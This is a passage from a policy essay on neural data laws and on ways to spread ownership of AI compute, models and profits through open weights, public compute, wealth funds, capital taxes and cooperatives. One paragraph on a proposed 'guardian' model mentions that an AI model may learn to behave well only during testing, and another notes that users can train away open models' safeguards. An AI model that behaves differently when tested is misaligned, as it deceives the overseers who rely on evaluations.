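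The American laws have gaps here as well. Vermont's exempts internal use of data to improve products if the customer would reasonably expect that use, and a company would surely argue that improving its decoder qualifies. Connecticut requires companies to state whether they use personal data to train large language models, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*, but this disclosure doesn't stop the training. California recently widened its right to delete to cover data a business collected about a person from other sources, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). However, a model's weights are not obviously data about any one person.

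A more modest law could require companies to leave the recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion out of each new version of their models. Companies replace their models regularly, so this would cost them little, and a person's recordings would no longer have any influence once the company retired the old model. Users would have a reason to hesitate before requesting deletion, though, because losing the recordings that fitted the decoder to their own brain might make their device work less well.

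### What one person's recordings are worth

If neural data is valuable, users might bargain with it as workers do with labor, but this is difficult because AI developers learn from patterns that many people share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe models that researchers train on large pools of brain recordings and then adapt to new patients with little extra data. One, BrainWave, learned from more than 40,000 hours of recordings.

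Seven people who each wore an implant for sixteen waking hours a day could exceed BrainWave's total in a year, since each would produce 5,840 hours. Recordings would soon be plentiful, but developers would still need variety. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such models' success with unfamiliar patients partly to training on thousands of different people. A patient with a rare condition might therefore have data worth selling. So might the first few dozen people with a new implant, although most of them are in trials where they have already agreed to share their data.

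An ordinary user among a million has very little bargaining power. Suppose a decoder earns its owner $100 million a year, was trained on a million people's recordings, and gains the same value from each tenfold increase in the number of people. Going from one person to a million takes six such increases, so each is worth about $16.7 million a year. The next table shows what the company would lose if some users had withheld their recordings from the start. All the numbers are invented.

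| Who withholds | The company's annual loss | Loss per person withholding |
|---|---|---|
| One user | $7 | $7 |
| 500,000 users | $5 million | $10 |
| 900,000 users | $16.7 million | $19 |
| 999,000 users | $50 million | $50 |
| Everyone | $100 million | $100 |

The last column shows the most each person could hope to be paid. One user could ask for at most $7 a year, and the company would probably rather lose her than negotiate. A larger group could get more per person, but even if nine users in ten refused, the company would keep 83% of the value. A data strike would need to be close to universal to hurt the company, which makes it much harder to win than a strike at a car factory.

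If returns to data fell more slowly than this, smaller groups would have more leverage. Pooling data through trusted representatives, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose, would help in either case because it would at least get users past the first row.

Genetic data gives a rough idea of what personal data sells for. When the testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought it for $305 million. That was roughly $20 for each of its 15 million or so customers, a price that also covered the rest of the business. Customers had the right to delete their data before the sale, and many did, but they had no right to any of the proceeds.

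### Privacy, property and loyalty

A privacy law gives people a say over what others do with information about them, whoever holds it. When Delaware's governor signed his state's law, he spoke of data as property instead. "Your data should belong to you, not the highest bidder," he said, according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents And Businesses*. The law gives users only part of two of Honoré's rights of ownership, the right to exclude others and the right to manage, and it gives them no right to income.

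True property rights in neural data would let people license or sell their recordings. The serious drawback is that a sale is normally final, whereas most privacy laws let people withdraw consent. People short of money would be the first to sell, and they would give up a lot for around $20 each.

An American case shows how courts can treat such claims. In 1976, surgeons removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, and his doctor used the cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. In 1990, the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore did not own the cells once they had left his body, so he could not claim them as stolen property and had no right to the profits. But he could sue the doctor, on whom he depended, for failing to disclose his financial interest before the operation.

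A fiduciary duty protected Moore. It requires someone such as a doctor or lawyer to act in the interest of a person who has to trust them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to extend this duty to AI models that interpret brain signals. They argue that a user can't check how a model has read her brain the way she can check a word she typed, and that the model may act within milliseconds on signals she isn't aware of. Privacy law limits who sees her data but does much less to stop a system from nudging her.

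They propose three duties:

- Loyalty, which means not putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's, and telling her about anything that might affect this.
- Care, which covers competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own decisions.
- Confidentiality, which limits how much of her brain data the system exposes and requires informed consent for sharing it.

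They would also build the duties into the software. One model would decode the signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian" model would block or redirect any proposal that broke the duties. In their main example, a paralyzed person controls a robotic arm, and the system detects brain activity that comes before the person is aware of deciding to reach. The guardian would let the system use this activity to become more responsive, but not to start the movement before the person had consciously chosen it.

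This is a better answer than privacy law to Lukes's worry that power can shape what people want, but the company being checked would normally own the guardian. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that developers set the limits of such safeguards and may change them under financial pressure, and that a model may learn to behave well only during testing. They therefore also want independent review boards, continuous monitoring and legal penalties. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) raised another difficulty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, which is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that harms users. Legislators could settle that conflict by ranking the duty to users first, but shareholders would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

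An enforceable duty of loyalty could also make it hard for a provider to justify cutting off users because of a quarrel with another company, as happened to Cursor's customers. The duty could not keep a bankrupt company running, and providers would still control prices, upgrades and the model itself. By Pettit's standard, users would be much safer but still wouldn't control the provider's power over them.

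### What defenders of privacy law can say

Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* reports that Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, said the neural privacy laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect neural data itself, not to regulate AI that uses it. It would therefore be unfair to blame these laws for failing to spread wealth or control.

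*Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, cites a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies set no limits on the neural data they could collect. Under Montana's law, a company needs a person's express consent before it gives their neural data to an insurer or employer, and the government normally needs a warrant or court-issued subpoena to search a neural data company's records. These rules also have political value, because they would leave an owner or official with less intimate evidence for identifying the organizers of a movement of linked people.

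The laws' narrow aim also helped them pass. No legislator voted against California's law, and only one opposed Montana's. A bill that also gave users a share of the revenue or a right to the decoder would have taken something valuable from companies, and would surely have met the kind of resistance that defeated the broader definitions.

Defenders of neural data laws are right that a law can succeed at protecting privacy without attempting more. How well these laws work will depend on whether officials bring cases, and most are too new to tell. But if linking minds to AI is to spread power, as some people hope, users would need more than privacy.

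## Ways to spread ownership, not only access

Privacy laws give people some control over records of their brains, but the chips and models would still belong to someone else. Legislatures, companies and users could move some of the ownership rights Honoré listed to ordinary people, or limit what owners may do with the rights they keep.

| Arrangement | Rights that reach ordinary people | Who can take them back | Main cost | What exists |
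|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Use, management and exclusion | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded | The hardware, and training the next model | Many models, the strongest mostly Chinese |
| Public compute | Use, usually by application | The government that funds it | Chips, buildings and power | Facilities for researchers and small firms |
| Basic compute share | Use, and perhaps sale | Whoever issues the shares | Revenue the chips would otherwise earn | Only proposals |
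| Public wealth fund | Income | The legislature | Buying shares, or taking them from current holders | Funds built on oil and minerals, proposals for AI |
| Compute cooperative | Use, income and a vote on management | Creditors, or a majority of members | Hardware, staff and members' time | Electricity cooperatives |
| Bargaining over data | Some exclusion and income | Buyers, who can refuse to deal | Organizing very large groups | Small data cooperatives |
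| Continuity duty | None, but the provider's right to exclude shrinks | Legislatures and courts | Reserves and higher prices | Rules for telephone and power companies |

### Running a model at home

Users can't be cut off from an open-weight model that runs on their own machine, but it is weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

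Other measures give different sizes for the gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on an index where the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some testers may have used hosts that ran the open models badly. If Epoch's figure had the same bias, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

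Open models' lag of four to eight months hardly matters for everyday work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that closed developers make their money from. The lag would matter much more in a contest with the owners of the newest model, particularly if AI improves at an accelerating rate.

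These models are too big for most people's hardware. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes seven, which cost about $240,000 at the 2022 price. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At the same precision, it would need 18 H100s, costing over $600,000.

A good desktop computer can run a smaller model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which takes up about 60 gigabytes. It scored 141 on Epoch's index, about the same as a closed model released six months earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scored 150. Newer small models will do better, but the four-month lag applies to people with access to a server.

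### Who pays for the next model

A downloaded model keeps working but falls behind newer ones. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 about eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, so following the leaders seems to take much less compute than leading.

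Developing an open model still costs a lot, and the developer earns nothing from people who run it at home. Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from 2026, as available only through Alibaba's service. In Windows on Theory, Barak worries that the United States is falling behind on open weights. People who rely on open models own their copies, but they depend on a few companies, most of them Chinese, to keep publishing new models.

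Open weights protect users from disconnection, but that protection is also the main objection to them. The US government took Fable 5 offline with a letter, but it couldn't have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Users can also train away an open model's safeguards. Barak replies that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedoms, and that an attempt at perfect safety would fail and also cost people their liberty. That is a good argument against banning open weights in general, but it is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since one user in a billion could be enough.

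Developers could reduce the risk by publishing weights only after defenders had used the model to find and fix the weaknesses it exposed. The present lag already gives defenders some of this time, though unintentionally. For the few models that would still be too dangerous, a public or cooperative host could offer wide access without releasing the weights, but users could lose that access.

### Public compute

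The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with other agencies and private companies contributing compute. Researchers and teachers apply for time on it. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but building it depends on funding. European governments jointly fund supercomputers that researchers and smaller companies can use for AI. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the European Union wants to build several sites with around 100,000 each.

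JUPITER has a little over 1% as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent. Public compute on this scale can help universities test AI companies' claims or train modest open models, but it can't serve a whole population. Its users also get only time on a machine they don't own, which a later government could close.

### A share of compute for everyone

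In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman wondered whether people might one day receive a universal basic compute share instead of a basic income. Each person would get a slice of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or give away.

Sharing ownership of AI chips among everyone on earth would give each person little cash. If the owners of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, rented them out nonstop for $2.50 an hour each, they would earn about $440 billion a year, or $53 per person.

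Pooling the shares would make them much more useful. A million people would control about 2,400 H100-equivalents. Running at a third of their top speed, those chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run in under three months. Ten million people could repeat GPT-5's in about the same time, if Epoch's estimate is right. They would also have to pay for staff and data, and for experiments, which often take more compute than the final run. Still, pooling is a possible way to fund the next open model.

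Altman's slice of compute would give people ownership rights only if the law guaranteed their share and let them decide what to run on it. People could not train a rival model with an allowance of answers from GPT-7, and OpenAI could change the terms.

### A dividend from AI profits

A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of a population and can pay people a yearly dividend. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. Alaska puts part of its oil and mineral income into the fund and has paid nearly every resident a dividend each year since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

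Alaskans can't sell their stake, and the dividend isn't guaranteed. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Letting people sell their stakes risks concentrating ownership. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

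OpenAI proposes an AI fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which Altman called a starting point. The fund would pay dividends directly to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week* reports that the national government would manage the fund, AI companies would provide some of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI would benefit if a modest fund headed off harsher measures. *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*, from the minor news site OraCore, contrasts OpenAI's plan with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% tax paid in stock.

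To see what such a fund might pay, suppose that:

- AI companies earn $1 trillion a year after tax.
- The fund owns 10% of every one of them.
- The companies pay out all their profits, and the fund passes on everything it receives.
- The recipients are the 340 million people who live in the United States.

The fund would receive $100 billion a year and pay each American $294. If the companies kept half of their profits to invest, the dividend would be $147. If the fund paid everyone in the world instead, each person would get about $12. At Sanders's 50%, each American would get about $1,470.

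A trillion dollars is a large pool by current standards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, and they have yet to earn most of that back. Paying every American $1,000 a month from a 10% stake would take profits of about $41 trillion a year, more than the American economy now produces. A 10% fund could therefore replace wages only if AI made the economy many times larger.

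Buying shares for the fund would be expensive too. If the companies were worth 25 times their yearly profit, a 10% stake would cost $2.5 trillion, or about $7,400 per American. The government could instead require each company to issue new shares to the fund. A company with 900 shares would issue 100 more, so its existing owners would hold 90% and the company would pay no cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour such equity taxes for companies that make generative AI.

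Any government would also have to choose between paying people now and building up the fund. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), inequality was lowest when the government paid tax revenue straight back to households, but the public then owned nothing. When the government saved the money in a fund, domestic ownership rose, but inequality fell less in the near term. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

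### Taxing capital when labor is replaceable

Fixed dividends may not be enough if wealth keeps concentrating. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are worth little without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose.

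Trammell and Patel expect this correction to stop once machines can do all the work. Nearly all income would then go to capital, which people own very unequally. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income Gini might settle around 0.95. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

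They see a steep, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to limit inequality, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. Taxing land and other natural resources would be simpler because their owners can't move them abroad, but those resources earn only about 5% of world income.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, software grows faster than hardware, so compute and robots become the bottleneck and their share of income rises towards 100%. The paper concludes that only policies that target who owns this capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality. If this is right, free open-weight models would not spread income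 much by themselves, because most of the gains would go to the chips' owners.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labor's share of income may fall a long way without reaching zero. For capital to outgrow labor forever, the return on new machines must always exceed the return savers require plus the rate at which the machines lose value. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, the return has to stay above 33% however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes chips obsolete sooner.

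Albrecht's other objection is that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers want a 5% return after tax and the government takes a fifth of it. A machine must then earn 6.25% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 5% and 6.25%. Workers have less equipment, so they produce less and earn lower wages. If every country adopted the tax, investors couldn't escape it by investing abroad, but they could still save less.

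Albrecht's point about wages is convincing as long as people live mainly on them, but not in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where there are hardly any wages left to reduce. They accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth would come from accumulating capital. A flat tax on consumption would avoid most of that slowdown, but they argue that ownership would still concentrate in the end.

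A public fund might avoid part of the problem. If it bought shares at the market price, investors would earn the same return as before, but the government would have to fund the purchases. A one-off issue of shares to the fund would affect only existing companies, so it would discourage little new investment unless investors expected the government to repeat it.

### Can owners move their capital abroad?

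Capital can escape a tax faster when returns are high. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this takes a year or less. Robot factories that needed no local workers could also be built almost anywhere. A country that attracted enough of them might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it for its low taxes.

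Tax systems already do a poor job of taxing the richest people. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance* (2026) cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's figures for France, where working-class people pay an effective tax rate of around 45% and the ultra-rich pay 13%.

Owners of compute are less able to move for now, since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and need large power connections. A claim on a company's shares is also harder to escape than a tax on its buildings, because it covers profits from data centers in any country. The company could still move its legal home, so governments would need to act before this became easy. Poorer countries can't tax companies based elsewhere, but they could buy shares in them, as Norway does with its oil money.

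### Machines and data that members own

Members of a cooperative own it together and usually have one vote each, however much they have invested. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, partly because private companies saw little profit in connecting the rest. Farmers formed cooperatives, borrowed from the federal government and built their own lines. Hundreds of these cooperatives still operate.

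A compute cooperative could work in the same way. Analysts have put the price of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks at about $3 million. According to Epoch's calibrated figures, a rack running Kimi K2.6 could serve about 3,600 people at once with medium-length inputs, at a hardware cost of about $830 each. If the hardware lasts five years, that is less than a $20 monthly subscription, even after allowing something for power and staff. With the long inputs that agents use, a rack could serve only about 300 people, at a cost of $10,000 each.

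The members would decide what to run and whom to exclude, so this arrangement would give them more of Honoré's ownership rights than a dividend does. They would still need others to publish good models and sell them chips.

Vincent and colleagues think open models alone may not spread power, because using them profitably takes capital. A compute cooperative could also run the kind of data pool they propose, giving its members somewhere to use their data if negotiations with AI companies failed. By Emerson's rule, having that alternative would make the members less dependent on those companies.

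### Duties to keep the service running

A continuity duty limits an owner's freedom to end a service but doesn't change who owns it. American telephone companies have long needed federal permission to end service to a community. A similar rule for neural links could require providers to give notice, have a good reason, and help users move to another provider. It would need an exception for a model that was causing serious harm.

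Notice is of little use if the company has run out of money, as Second Sight and NeuroVista did. Operators of American nuclear plants must set money aside to dismantle them, and implant makers could fund future support in a similar way. Supporting 10,000 users for ten years at $1,000 a year each would cost $100 million, about two-fifths of what Merge Labs raised in January 2026. A requirement that large could keep small companies out of the market, leaving users with fewer alternatives. Collecting a fee for each implant would spread the cost, but the earliest users would have the least protection.

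### The state as owner

If private property no longer encouraged work, the state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel mention this option but prefer to redistribute capital itself, because they want to spread power as well as income. Buterin warned in his 80,000 Hours interview that putting all power in one organization would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

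A public wealth fund carries a milder form of the same risk. If it votes its shares, the government gains influence over the companies that answer citizens' questions. If it doesn't, citizens receive income but no control, like pension savers who own Microsoft shares through a fund. A legislature could cap the fund's stake in any one company, as Norway does, or let each citizen vote their part of the shares, although the founders of Meta and Anthropic would still win those votes.

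Any claim on paper also depends on a government to enforce it. Rulers with automated armies and no need for workers might stop honouring citizens' shares. Trammell and Patel answer that people could keep some power through their ability to do damage, which they hope would be enough to give people a say but not enough to cause catastrophe. It is hard to see how anyone could arrange that balance. Hardware owned by many people is safer than a dividend, though a determined government could seize that too.

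### What a neural link would add

In the earlier contest example, with both exponents at 1, the ten people with little capital held 9% of the influence. If the capital were spread evenly among all eleven people, the ten would hold 91%. Linking everyone makes no difference in either case.

Ability still matters if the former owner keeps an advantage. Suppose capital is spread evenly among the former owner and ten others, but the former owner is ten times as able, perhaps because of a better AI model. The ten others together hold only 50%. Equal ability would raise this to 91%. Sharing ownership without sharing access could therefore leave people with assets that somebody else knows how to use much better.

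Good AI on an ordinary screen might supply most of that ability. A neural link would have to do something a keyboard can't, such as convey people's intentions more accurately or help cooperative members follow what their managers are doing. If the speed of human choice is the limit, as Zheng and Meister argue, the extra gain may be small for people who can type or speak, though it could be very large for those who can't.

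A link between minds and AI would be safer to adopt once users owned the machines it depends on. Someone connected to a cooperative's servers could still lose access after a bad vote or a power cut, but not because of a dispute between two companies. This is a good reason to spread ownership before linking minds to AI, and it would hold even if the link were never built.
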